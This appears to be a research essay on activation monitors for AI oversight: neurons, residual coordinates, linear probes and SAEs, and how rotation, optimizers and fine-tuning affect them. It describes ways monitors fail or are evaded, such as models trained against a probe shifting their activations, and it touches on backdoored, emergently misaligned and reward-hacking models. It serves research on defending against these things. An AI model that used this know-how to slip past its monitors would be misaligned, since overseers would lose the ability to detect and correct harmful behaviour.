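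Random text is an easy test of a neuron's description. Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado but its description is "places in the American West". Few random passages mention either, so the judge would nearly always be right. The error would show up only on passages about other Western places, such as Utah or Nevada. An overseer needs descriptions that are accurate even on such closely related passages, because a hacking alarm has to distinguish an attack from a lesson on computer security.

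The other tests require more precise descriptions. In one, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. In another, a model used the description to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

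These results apply mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%, and that descriptions are also most precise there. By that standard, a neuron is strongly positive on about 30 tokens in an average text of 1,000 tokens, so an alarm for something rare would need a much higher threshold.

The researchers traced how other neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output, instead of asking whether all the texts that activate it are alike. They grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that was far more important than the rest. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

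The network can distinguish these modes because the neuron combines with different neurons in each, but a monitor that reads only that neuron lacks this context.

Results also depend on the text used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers should test their explanations on unfamiliar inputs, since overseers care most about behavior that nobody anticipated. The post suggests trying random words, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

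The post includes no measurements, so it doesn't show that descriptions fail on such inputs. But the concern is reasonable, and Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Jailbreaks are the most important case for a safety monitor, because the person writing the prompt may be trying to make harmful text look harmless.

A neuron can respond to more than one thing even when its description scores highly. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into more specific parts and illustrates the method with three neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 270M. Neuron 543 had an automated interpretability score of 0.93, although it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Neuron 331, which responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, scored 0.79. Three examples from a very small model can't show how common this is, but they show that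 overseers should check what activates a neuron instead of relying on its score.

### How many jobs a neuron has

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% weren't yet understood.

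The estimate is that 90% of poles, not 90% of neurons, have one main job. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs could still differ.

Cammarata warns that the figure depends on the activation threshold and on what counts as a single concept. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks broader when weak activations are included. Cammarata's tool also classified some of the neuron's activations as unrelated because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

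Some of the connections between the things a neuron responds to make sense only after someone has traced them. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as ordinary generalization, not an arbitrary mixture. But as with the neuron whose response spread from yellow flowers to broccoli, a high value alone doesn't show which of the three strings the text contained.

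Older audits found far fewer interpretable neurons. In a one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons themselves have improved. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test the 90% estimate.

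Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have several unrelated uses on different inputs, as the neuron that adds "John" does.

In one audit, neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network. Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. Neurons are therefore more promising to an overseer as signs of a general subject than as the sole location of a particular fact.

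A neuron's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on a choice of test text. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compare a neuron's weights with the model's vectors for the tokens in its vocabulary, which gives one number per token. If the neuron promotes a few related tokens much more than the rest, these numbers have high kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues observed this pattern in neurons that encode a single coherent concept.

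Unlike the kurtosis of the residual stream, this kurtosis doesn't change when the stream is rotated, because the neuron's weights and the token vectors rotate together. It can therefore identify a readable neuron even in a model whose residual axes have no special role. But it uses only the weights, so it can't show when the neuron activates. The researchers use it to separate neurons into simpler parts, which would be unnecessary if every neuron already encoded one concept.

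### Whether other directions would do as well

None of the headline figures (2.9%, 95%, 90% and 1%) comes from comparing neurons with other directions in the same layer, so they don't show whether the neuron axes are special.

An older study, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared neurons with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first 30 or so of 2,048 components tended to be highly interpretable, but the rest were not noticeably better than neurons. So neurons are not always the most readable directions. But a few readable components cannot replace a whole readable basis, and finding the components requires collecting activations from many texts.

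The same study raised a problem that also affects the recent audits. Each of its learned features subtracted a threshold and set negative results to zero, which removed weak activations and much of the noise. Neurons or random directions might also look more readable if researchers treated them the same way.

Tigges and colleagues focus on strong activations, and Cammarata's figures improve when only those are counted. A fair baseline has to apply the same cutoff to random directions. Otherwise, part of neurons' apparent advantage could come from ignoring the activations that are hardest to explain. *Network Dissection* treated rotated and unrotated units the same way, but it studied an image classifier.

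### Comparing models trained with Adam and Muon

If neurons are as readable in models trained with Muon as in those trained with Adam, their readability can't depend on Adam. The audited models allow a rough comparison. Meta's 2024 report on the Llama 3 models names AdamW as the optimizer for the largest version, and the 8-billion-parameter version very likely used it too. Alibaba trained the first Qwen models with AdamW, so it probably did the same for Qwen3, though that is less certain. Kimi K3 was trained with Muon.

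Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3 and Qwen3-32B, as the symmetry argument predicts. Kimi K3 is also a better test for neurons than Muon models usually are for residual coordinates, because Muon normally trains the matrices on either side of the neurons, while the parameters that developers often train with Adam act directly on the residual stream.

The comparison between Kimi K3 and Qwen3-32B is weak evidence. Cammarata's essay describes the Kimi K3 results in one sentence without giving separate figures, and its word "similar" could cover a sizable difference. The models also come from different developers and differ in size, training data and architecture. Kimi K3 has trillions of parameters, while Qwen3-32B is a dense model with 32 billion. In Cammarata's image models, larger networks had neurons with more specific meanings. If the same is true of language models, Kimi K3's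 size could make up for any harm that Muon does to readability.

A lenient standard could also hide an effect of the optimizer. If a neuron passes whenever its main uses seem related, nearly all neurons may pass in both models, even if one optimizer makes neurons much broader. Measuring how often a neuron's supposed subject is present when its value is high would be more sensitive to this difference.

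Other possible causes are also hard to isolate. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts layers may have made neurons sparser. Newer models tend to have both, which fits this suggestion, but they also tend to have more parameters and training data. The k-means result raises the possibility that part of the improvement in expert neurons comes from which tokens reach them. An audit can show that a model's neurons are readable, but not which of the developer's choices made them so.

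Researchers could separate the optimizer's effect from most other causes of a privileged basis by auditing the 1.2-billion-parameter models from *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, which compared Muon with AdamW. Raters who didn't know which optimizer was used would score neurons and random directions in each model, with near misses among the test passages and the same cutoff for weak activations. If neurons scored higher than random directions by similar margins in both models, we could rule out a large effect of the optimizer at that size.

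## Monitors that read single units, compared with probes and sparse autoencoders

A privileged basis matters to overseers only if their monitors depend on it. We can test which monitors do by rotating a model's residual stream, folding the rotation into the weights so that the model behaves as before, and seeing which monitors still work.

### Rotating the model under four monitors

Let x be the residual vector and Q the rotation, so the rotated model has Qx where the original had x. An overseer can leave a monitor unchanged, apply the same rotation to it, or build a new one.

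A threshold on one MLP neuron keeps working after a rotation is folded into the weights, because the neurons' values don't change. The monitor has no direction vector that would need rotating, and a new search for the best neuron would find the same one. The rotation does change the neuron's output vector, from v to Qv.

A threshold on one residual coordinate fails when the residual stream is rotated. Suppose coordinate 2,760 averages 5 on harmful text and 0 on harmless text, and each of the model's 4,096 coordinates varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.5 then misclassifies about 0.6% of texts. A Hadamard rotation spreads the difference evenly across all the coordinates, leaving 5/64, or about 0.08, in each. A threshold on any one of them is wrong about 48% of the time. With a fully random rotation, even the best coordinate would be wrong about 44% of the time.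 Applying the same rotation to the monitor recovers the original reading exactly, but the monitor then computes a weighted sum of all 4,096 coordinates, which makes it a linear probe.

A linear probe, which computes a score w · x + b, also fails if it isn't updated when an orthogonal matrix Q changes the activations from x to Qx. Replacing w with Qw restores every score, because (Qw) · (Qx) = w · x. A nonlinear probe that begins by multiplying the activations by a full matrix A can be fixed in the same way, by replacing A with AQᵀ, because (AQᵀ)(Qx) = Ax.

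An SAE computes its feature activations as f = ReLU(Ex + c) and reconstructs x as Df + e. If a rotation changes x to Qx, an unmodified SAE also fails, but replacing E with EQᵀ, D with QD and e with Qe leaves every entry of f unchanged. SAE training usually minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on f. This penalty privileges the SAE's own axes but doesn't depend on the model's, so an SAE retrained after the rotation can do just as well. It may learn a somewhat different dictionary, as can happen when an SAE is trained twice on the same activations.

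One feature on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs SAE features, shows no preference for the residual axes. It comes from Pythia-70M, a language model with 512 residual coordinates, and responds to references to safety. Its three largest coordinates each make up only 0.7% of the direction's total absolute value. The same is true of a random direction, where the largest coordinates are about 3 standard deviations in size and the average absolute value is about 0.8, so each of the largest makes up about 3 ÷ (0.8 × 512), or 0.7%, of the total. This is only one example, from a very small model.

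| Monitor | Left alone | Rotated to match | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one neuron | Works | Nothing to rotate | Finds the same neuron |
| Threshold on one residual coordinate | Fails | Works, but as a linear probe | Close to chance in the example |
| Linear probe | Fails | Works exactly | Depends on how it is trained |
| SAE on the residual stream | Fails | Works exactly | Can do as well, perhaps with a different dictionary |

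### When retraining a probe brings the axes back

Training a linear probe with an L2 penalty means choosing w and b to minimize

Σ loss(yᵢ, w · xᵢ + b) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of text i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the rotated model, xᵢ becomes Qxᵢ. For any probe w in the original axes, Qw gives the same scores in the rotated ones and has the same length, so its total is the same. The lowest achievable total must then be the same too. With the usual logistic loss, only one probe reaches that minimum. The retrained probe is therefore exactly Qw, and it gives every text the same score as before, including texts outside the training set.

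An L1 penalty on the weights depends on the axes. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, and we fit the probe by least squares. The penalty then moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the ideal probe has a weight of 1 on coordinate 2,760 and 0 elsewhere, a shift of 0.02 reduces that weight to 0.98. After a Hadamard rotation, the ideal probe has 4,096 weights of size 1/64, or about 0.016, and the same shift sets them all to zero. A weaker penalty would avoid this, but it would also lose the main benefit of L1, which is that a probe can learn from fewer labeled examples when the signal lies on a few axes.

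The common step of rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before training also makes the result depend on the axes. In the original axes, rescaling shrinks an outlier coordinate a lot, but after a rotation the outlier is spread across several coordinates.

Adam affects the path training takes. When all the weights start at zero, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, this difference is 5 at coordinate 2,760 and close to zero elsewhere, yet Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount. The resulting probe adds or subtracts all the coordinates equally, and their combined noise has a standard deviation of 64, much larger than the difference of 5. After a Hadamard rotation, the difference has the same size in every coordinate. With enough examples to get the signs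 right, Adam's first step then points exactly along the difference, so at this stage the rotated axes are better for the probe than the original ones.

Later steps correct a bad start, and if training continues to the minimum of the L2-penalized loss, Adam and SGD arrive at the same probe whichever axes are used. But developers may not train that way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains probes with AdamW for 1,000 passes through the data. With AdamW, the weights need not settle at that minimum.

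Any loss from rotation is probably small compared with the variation between training runs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starts differed considerably, especially nonlinear ones, and they recommend training many and keeping the best. To detect an effect of rotation, an experiment would need to train probes from many random starts in each set of axes.

### A direction that rotates with the model

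A rotation also preserves any direction defined by the model's own weights. In 2026, Guda proposed that one of these directions, the output matrix's row for the token the model predicts, is privileged. This direction changes with each prediction, so it is not a basis in the usual sense. In tests on language models from several developers, it lay about 84–87 degrees from the directions along which activations varied most between prompts.

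Guda removed the predicted token's direction, ranked the remaining directions by how much activations varied along them, and scrambled the top few while the model generated text. The output changed after about one token on average, compared with about 23 when Guda scrambled random directions.

Near-perpendicular angles are expected in 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction usually lies within about 2 degrees of perpendicular to any given axis. An angle of 84–87 degrees is, if anything, slightly closer to alignment than chance. Because the predicted token's direction is nearly perpendicular to the high-variance ones, removing it hardly changes which directions have the highest variance. The scrambling experiment may therefore mainly show that high-variance directions matter. Guda acknowledges that the random control is imperfect and suggests repeating the geometric analysis with other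 tokens as anchors.

### Detecting harmful text without labels

Shone and Dunlap tested individual MLP neurons as detectors of harmful text in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the J-lens, a tool that shows which words a neuron's output vector promotes. Neither method needed examples labeled as harmful or harmless.

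These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. An overseer without labels can't train a classifier, so the comparison with search is more relevant to them. They would still need to set a threshold, but they could do this by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms on ordinary harmless text.

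The result shows that some neurons make useful detectors, but it doesn't show that the neuron axes are the reason. To test whether they are, researchers would have to run the same selection procedure on randomly rotated neuron values.

### What developers use on deployed models

Nearly all the activation monitors that AI developers have described publicly are learned probes. Google has deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes that Kramár and colleagues studied read the residual stream at a middle layer of the model. Their best system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the other 8% of cases to a language model. It made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the difference is uncertain.

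*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that uses a linear probe to screen every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a shadow deployment, where the system recorded verdicts on real traffic without acting on them, it flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier version. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found one method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

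Reflection AI has built a probe for its model Beam and integrated it into two widely used programs for serving language models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares the probe's design with other developers' designs. The table shows four of the designs.

| Developer | Step applied to each token | How the probe combines tokens | What each training label covers |
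|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Moving average | One turn |
| Google | Small neural network | Attention within a moving window, then the maximum | Whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention that fades with distance | One turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Recurrent network with a running memory | One request, action or explanation |

All four probes learn their weights from labeled examples, and none reads a single named unit. The same is true of the other three probes in the comparison, which detect harmful output, misalignment and invented facts. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) also uses probes to catch models that cheat to earn a reward in training. Shone and Dunlap observe that most interpretability tools use learned features or directions and that few use neurons.

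Developers may have monitors they haven't described, including ones that read single neurons. Probes are not yet widespread either. Alfano and colleagues list three obstacles to using them: probes tend to be less accurate than language models used as monitors, they often can't show which part of a conversation is harmful, and they can slow down the model being monitored.

### The case for learned directions

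Learned probes are accurate when their developers have suitable labels. Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. They also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and the probe reduced the share of all attack attempts that succeeded undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had no feedback from the probe, and might have found ways around it with that feedback.

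The probe was trained on more than a million labeled passages from the same kinds of sources as the test. On short requests from a different benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models outperformed the probe when few false alarms were allowed. The probe also flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, and their improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

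Probes also need little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al.) found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

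A monitor that reads single units would save almost no computation compared with a linear probe. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates adds about 8,000. Most of the practical overhead comes from sources other than this arithmetic. When Reflection AI's probe shared hardware with the model, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, partly because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it. A single-unit monitor that held back tokens would cause some of the same delay.

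Methods that learn directions also depend less on chance differences between training runs. Retraining a model from a new random start breaks the old probe, just as it breaks a single-neuron monitor. But the developer can train a new probe on the same labeled examples without knowing anything about individual units.

### The case for single neurons

A neuron's main advantage over a probe is for behavior that nobody has seen yet, because labels are hardest to get there. An overseer who suspects that a model might do something new can search the neurons' descriptions for a match and set an alarm on that neuron the same day. A probe would need examples of the behavior, and artificial examples might differ from real ones in ways that the probe learns by mistake.

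Neurons are also easier to inspect. An overseer can look at the texts that activate a neuron to check when the monitor will flag something, and at the fixed vector the neuron adds to the residual stream to check what it does to the output. An overseer can't read either directly from a probe's weights, and the direction that best separates harmful from harmless activations may have no effect on the model's behavior. Shone and Dunlap steered a model with neurons' output vectors, which do affect behavior, about as well as with trained methods.

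A neuron that is easy to inspect can still be unreliable, because it can respond to several related things. Relying on single readings also makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If a neuron exceeds its threshold on one harmless token in a million, independently for each token, it would raise a false alarm in 0.1% of conversations with 1,000 tokens and 18% of those with 200,000. Anthropic's probe reduces false alarms by averaging its score over neighboring tokens. A neuron monitor could do the same without labels.

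SAEs are a compromise between the two. They learn their dictionary without labels, and people can inspect its entries one at a time. A 2024 study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used SAE features to build classifiers for text about biological weapons. The features helped in a few situations but made the classifiers considerably more complex, and classifiers trained on raw activations were a strong baseline. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) was more favorable, finding that SAE-based probes did better than ordinary ones when the monitor had little compute.

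Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, argues that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe that used only a few of those concepts might not work much better on new kinds of text than an ordinary probe. The same argument applies to neurons, because whether a request is harmful often depends on both its subject and its purpose, and there may be no single neuron that captures both.

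### What monitoring would lose without a privileged basis

The monitors that developers have described would work almost as well if the residual stream had no privileged basis, because they learn their own directions and developers could retrain them with the same labels. Only thresholds on individual residual coordinates would stop working, and no published monitor uses one. Removing outlier coordinates might even make probes easier to train, because no single coordinate would dominate the activations.

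Removing the privileged neuron axes would require a different activation function, which few developers have any reason to adopt. Without those axes, overseers would lose the label-free detectors that Shone and Dunlap tested, along with other methods that read individual neurons. Probes and SAEs on the residual stream could still work if the new network represented harmful content in a way they could learn, but no one has tested this in a large language model. The immediate loss would be small because these neuron methods are still research tools. It would matter more when an overseer needed to detect a new kind of behavior and had no labeled examples of it.

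## What fine-tuning does to the meaning of units

After overseers build a monitor for one version of a model, developers keep fine-tuning the model. They train it further on a smaller set of texts so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or does a particular job. A monitor on neuron 2,760 remains useful only if the neuron still responds to the same thing after fine-tuning.

### Why units should keep their places

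Fine-tuning starts from a network whose neurons already have roles, and it usually changes the weights only slightly. Reordering the neurons would take large changes. Suppose two neurons have incoming weight vectors that are perpendicular and equal in length. To swap the neurons, training would have to move each vector by about 1.41 times its length and change the outgoing weights to match. The swapped network would compute the same function, so the swap wouldn't lower the loss.

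Small weight changes can still shift a neuron's value. If a neuron reads an outlier coordinate that equals 20 on every token, changing the weight on that coordinate by 0.05 moves the neuron's input by 1 on every token. We should therefore expect fine-tuning to preserve what a neuron responds to more reliably than the scale of its activations.

No activation function fixes the coordinates of the residual stream. One of the researchers who replaced Adam with SGD in a 12-million-parameter transformer guessed that a model trained with Adam and then switched to SGD would keep its privileged basis. SGD doesn't favor the axes, but it doesn't move features off them either. No one has directly tested this guess yet.

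Random drift alone would not undo outliers quickly. For example, the earlier vector has 1,000 coordinates, with one equal to 20 and the rest standard normal. Adding an independent standard normal number to every coordinate lowers the kurtosis from 83 to about 30, still ten times the Gaussian value. But SGD's steps aren't random, and SGD could shrink an outlier if doing so lowered the loss.

SigLIP2 fits the conjecture, since this image encoder kept large outliers when researchers fine-tuned it with Muon after AdamW pretraining. However, Muon isn't SGD, and those outliers were in the MLP layers. Researchers could test the conjecture directly, with little compute, by training the small transformer with Adam, then switching to SGD and continuing to measure kurtosis. In a second run, they could rotate the residual stream and continue with Adam to see how quickly outliers grow along the new axes.

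### Neurons before and after

Most neurons seem to keep their subject through instruction tuning. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version by matching each neuron's incoming weights in W_up to tokens in the model's vocabulary. The best-matching token was the same in both versions for 75.4% of neurons and changed for the rest, about 113,000.

This measure counts even a switch from "dog" to "dogs" as a change, so it can overstate how much neurons change. It can also miss changes, because it leaves out the gate, which helps determine a neuron's value. One neuron kept its token, "dog", and when the researchers set that neuron to a very high value in the instruction-tuned model, the model always named dogs as its favorite animal, as expected.

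*CRANE* (2026) tested neurons' effects instead of their weights. It identified neurons that the base version of Llama-2-7B uses for particular languages, then disabled the same neurons in the chat version. Performance in the target language still fell in several tests, most clearly for Vietnamese. So at least some of the neurons had kept their function, though the result doesn't show what share did.

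Fine-tuning changes what other neurons respond to. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) studied neurons that respond to particular kinds of instruction and found that their activation patterns changed significantly with fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B, more neurons became instruction-specific, mainly in the early and late layers. In mixture-of-experts models, the same instructions still activated mostly the same experts, so the choice of expert seems more stable than the behavior of individual neurons.

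Fine-tuning can also change how a neuron affects the output without changing which text it responds to. Llama and Qwen base models already have late-layer neurons similar to those that control refusals in the chat versions. Changing these neurons affects whether a chat model refuses, but in a base model it alters only the content of the text. A detector that reads such neurons could still work after chat training even though the neurons' role has changed.

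Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. Researchers had deliberately trained unusual behavior into these models:

- a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off;
- emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes malicious in general;
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

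Shone and Dunlap located neurons behind the trained behaviors and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. In a separate case study, most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

OpenAI's research on SAE features also suggests reuse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that became malicious after narrow fine-tuning. The team looked for the SAE features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice (OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*). Several were related to misaligned personas and helped cause the behavior. But a fixed dictionary can reveal changes only in the features it contains, so this method could find reuse even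 if fine-tuning had also created new features. Comparing neurons directly avoids that limitation.

The neurons that overseers most want to watch may be less stable than average. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) scored each neuron by how much its activation differed between models with and without safety training. High-scoring neurons had a strong causal effect on safety, and their activations could predict a harmful response before the model wrote it. If the best detectors are among the neurons that safety training changes most, the 75.4% figure may be too optimistic for them.

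### The trace of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can shift the residual stream in a consistent direction, even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text before and after fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they averaged the difference in activations across samples for each of the first five token positions. They translated these average differences into words and added them to the activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary" and the altered answers were full of recipes.

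An AI agent given these results identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of 33 models, using at most five test prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Removing it made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better on ordinary text. Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace substantially, even at a tenth of the original amount. Training a model for general chat left little or no trace.

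This limits how far we can generalize from the models that Shone and Dunlap compared, because those also had narrow training. Changes that stand out in such models may be much fainter in a model fine-tuned on varied data.

A consistent shift can also invalidate a monitor's threshold. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to the residual stream on every token, the input of a neuron with incoming weights w moves by w · δ, ignoring normalization. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input on harmless text is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a monitor raises an alarm when the input exceeds 3. Then 0.13% of harmless tokens trigger the alarm. Increasing the input by 1 raises this to 2.3%, about 17 times as many, even though the neuron still responds to the same subject. The traces that Minder and colleagues measured generally carried less information later in the text, so a real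 shift would be less uniform.

### How far probes and SAEs drift

Researchers have measured drift in more detail for linear probes than for neurons. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar wording, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. It then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat version and a version fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

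After fine-tuning, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 from its range of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models.

Geometry explains part of this. If the two groups of activations form round clouds of equal size and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30 degrees. In the DeepSeek-R1 versions, the probes kept 88–98%, more than the angles predicted. Some of the rotation was probably in directions the probes ignore.

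The default threshold was less reliable than the ranking. On a second set of prompts, which sounded harmful but were benign, the probes flagged 29–42% when applied to the base models and 38–68% when applied to the DeepSeek-R1 versions.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage from fine-tuning. Duan trained probes for four tasks at six layers of two models, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The table shows how often the probes' performance dropped. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a 4-bit model.

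| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, by method | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The quantization results include a 4-bit format, which rounds much more coarsely than the 16- and 32-bit numbers Khatri compared. They suggest that rounding is a much smaller threat to linear probes than fine-tuning.

The two studies of fine-tuning disagree less than they seem to, partly because good transfer on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. Duan's most fragile probes, those for personal information, lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of tests. The most stable probes lost that much in 8% of tests, and they used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos. Tsatsos also chose the layers where harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to separate, while Duan tested a fixed range.

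The information had usually moved rather than disappeared. In the cases Duan checked, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired old probes without using labels, by running both versions of the model on the same texts, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the old probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, the old probe regained at least half the lost AUC or got back above 0.7.

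Further training can quickly make a probe useless. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps. A matrix plus a constant, again fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half the drift, so training had also stretched or skewed the activations.

Reinforcement learning may cause less drift. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that it rotated each prompt's activation vector by at most about one degree, compared with about 16 to 38 degrees for the DeepSeek-R1 versions. This result may not hold for longer or more varied reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning too, so overseers should still run the check on models trained this way.

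SAEs trained on a base model often work on its chat version, with exceptions. Tsatsos describes a 2024 comparison by Kissane and colleagues in which a base-model SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance on Mistral-7B, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base-model SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues later found that features from the base model stayed relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns. An alarm based on a single feature could therefore fail even if the SAE's overall reconstruction stayed good.

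We can't apply the failure rates for probes to neurons. A probe's weights stay fixed while the residual stream drifts during fine-tuning, but a neuron's incoming weights are part of the model and can adjust along with the stream. This protection depends on which weights developers train. If a LoRA adapter changes only the attention layers, the MLP weights stay fixed, and the neurons could be as exposed to drift as a probe.

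### Four ways a single-neuron monitor can fail

Fine-tuning may change a neuron's meaning, so that a neuron used to detect hacking starts responding to something else. The evidence from *Flash Interpretability*, *CRANE*, and Shone and Dunlap suggests that this is not the usual outcome, but it does not establish how often a neuron that works as a detector stops working.

The neuron may keep its meaning but change its scale, leaving the threshold too high or too low. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) found such changes in the 12 neurons that fine-tuning affected most, with some becoming consistently more active and others less. The study was small, and the most affected neurons aren't typical. The changed false-alarm rates that Tsatsos measured show a similar problem in probes.

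The behavior may move to other neurons while the monitored neuron stays the same. Yavuz's experiments, in which separate groups of neurons could each change an answer, suggest that models often have other neurons that could take over. The new instruction neurons in Llama-2-7B are also consistent with this, but no study has followed a harmful behavior from one neuron to another during ordinary fine-tuning. The risk is greater if developers penalize whatever the monitor detects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained against a fixed probe evaded it by shifting their activations, so the probe had to be refitted.

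Finally, the developer may replace the network with one trained from a new random start. The comparisons of separately trained image classifiers showed that this makes the neuron's number meaningless. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, has this effect only if the student starts from different weights. The DeepSeek-R1 versions that Tsatsos tested started from the same base models as their probes, so they kept the numbering.

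Overseers may be able to transfer a probe to a new model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) transferred linear probes between different models using unlabeled neutral text. Probes based on the difference between two classes' average activations transferred best. An overseer who monitors a single neuron would have to find a matching neuron in the new model, if one exists, or search the neurons' descriptions again.

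### Checking a monitor after an update

An overseer can test for all four failures by keeping a fixed set of texts and the original model's readings on it:

1. Before the first update, record every watched neuron's value on each token of the fixed texts.
2. After each update, run the new model on exactly the same tokens and read the neurons at the same point.
3. Correlate each neuron's new values with its old ones.
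4. Compare how often each neuron exceeds its threshold on harmless text.
5. Test the monitor on fresh labeled examples, including text that the updated model has written.

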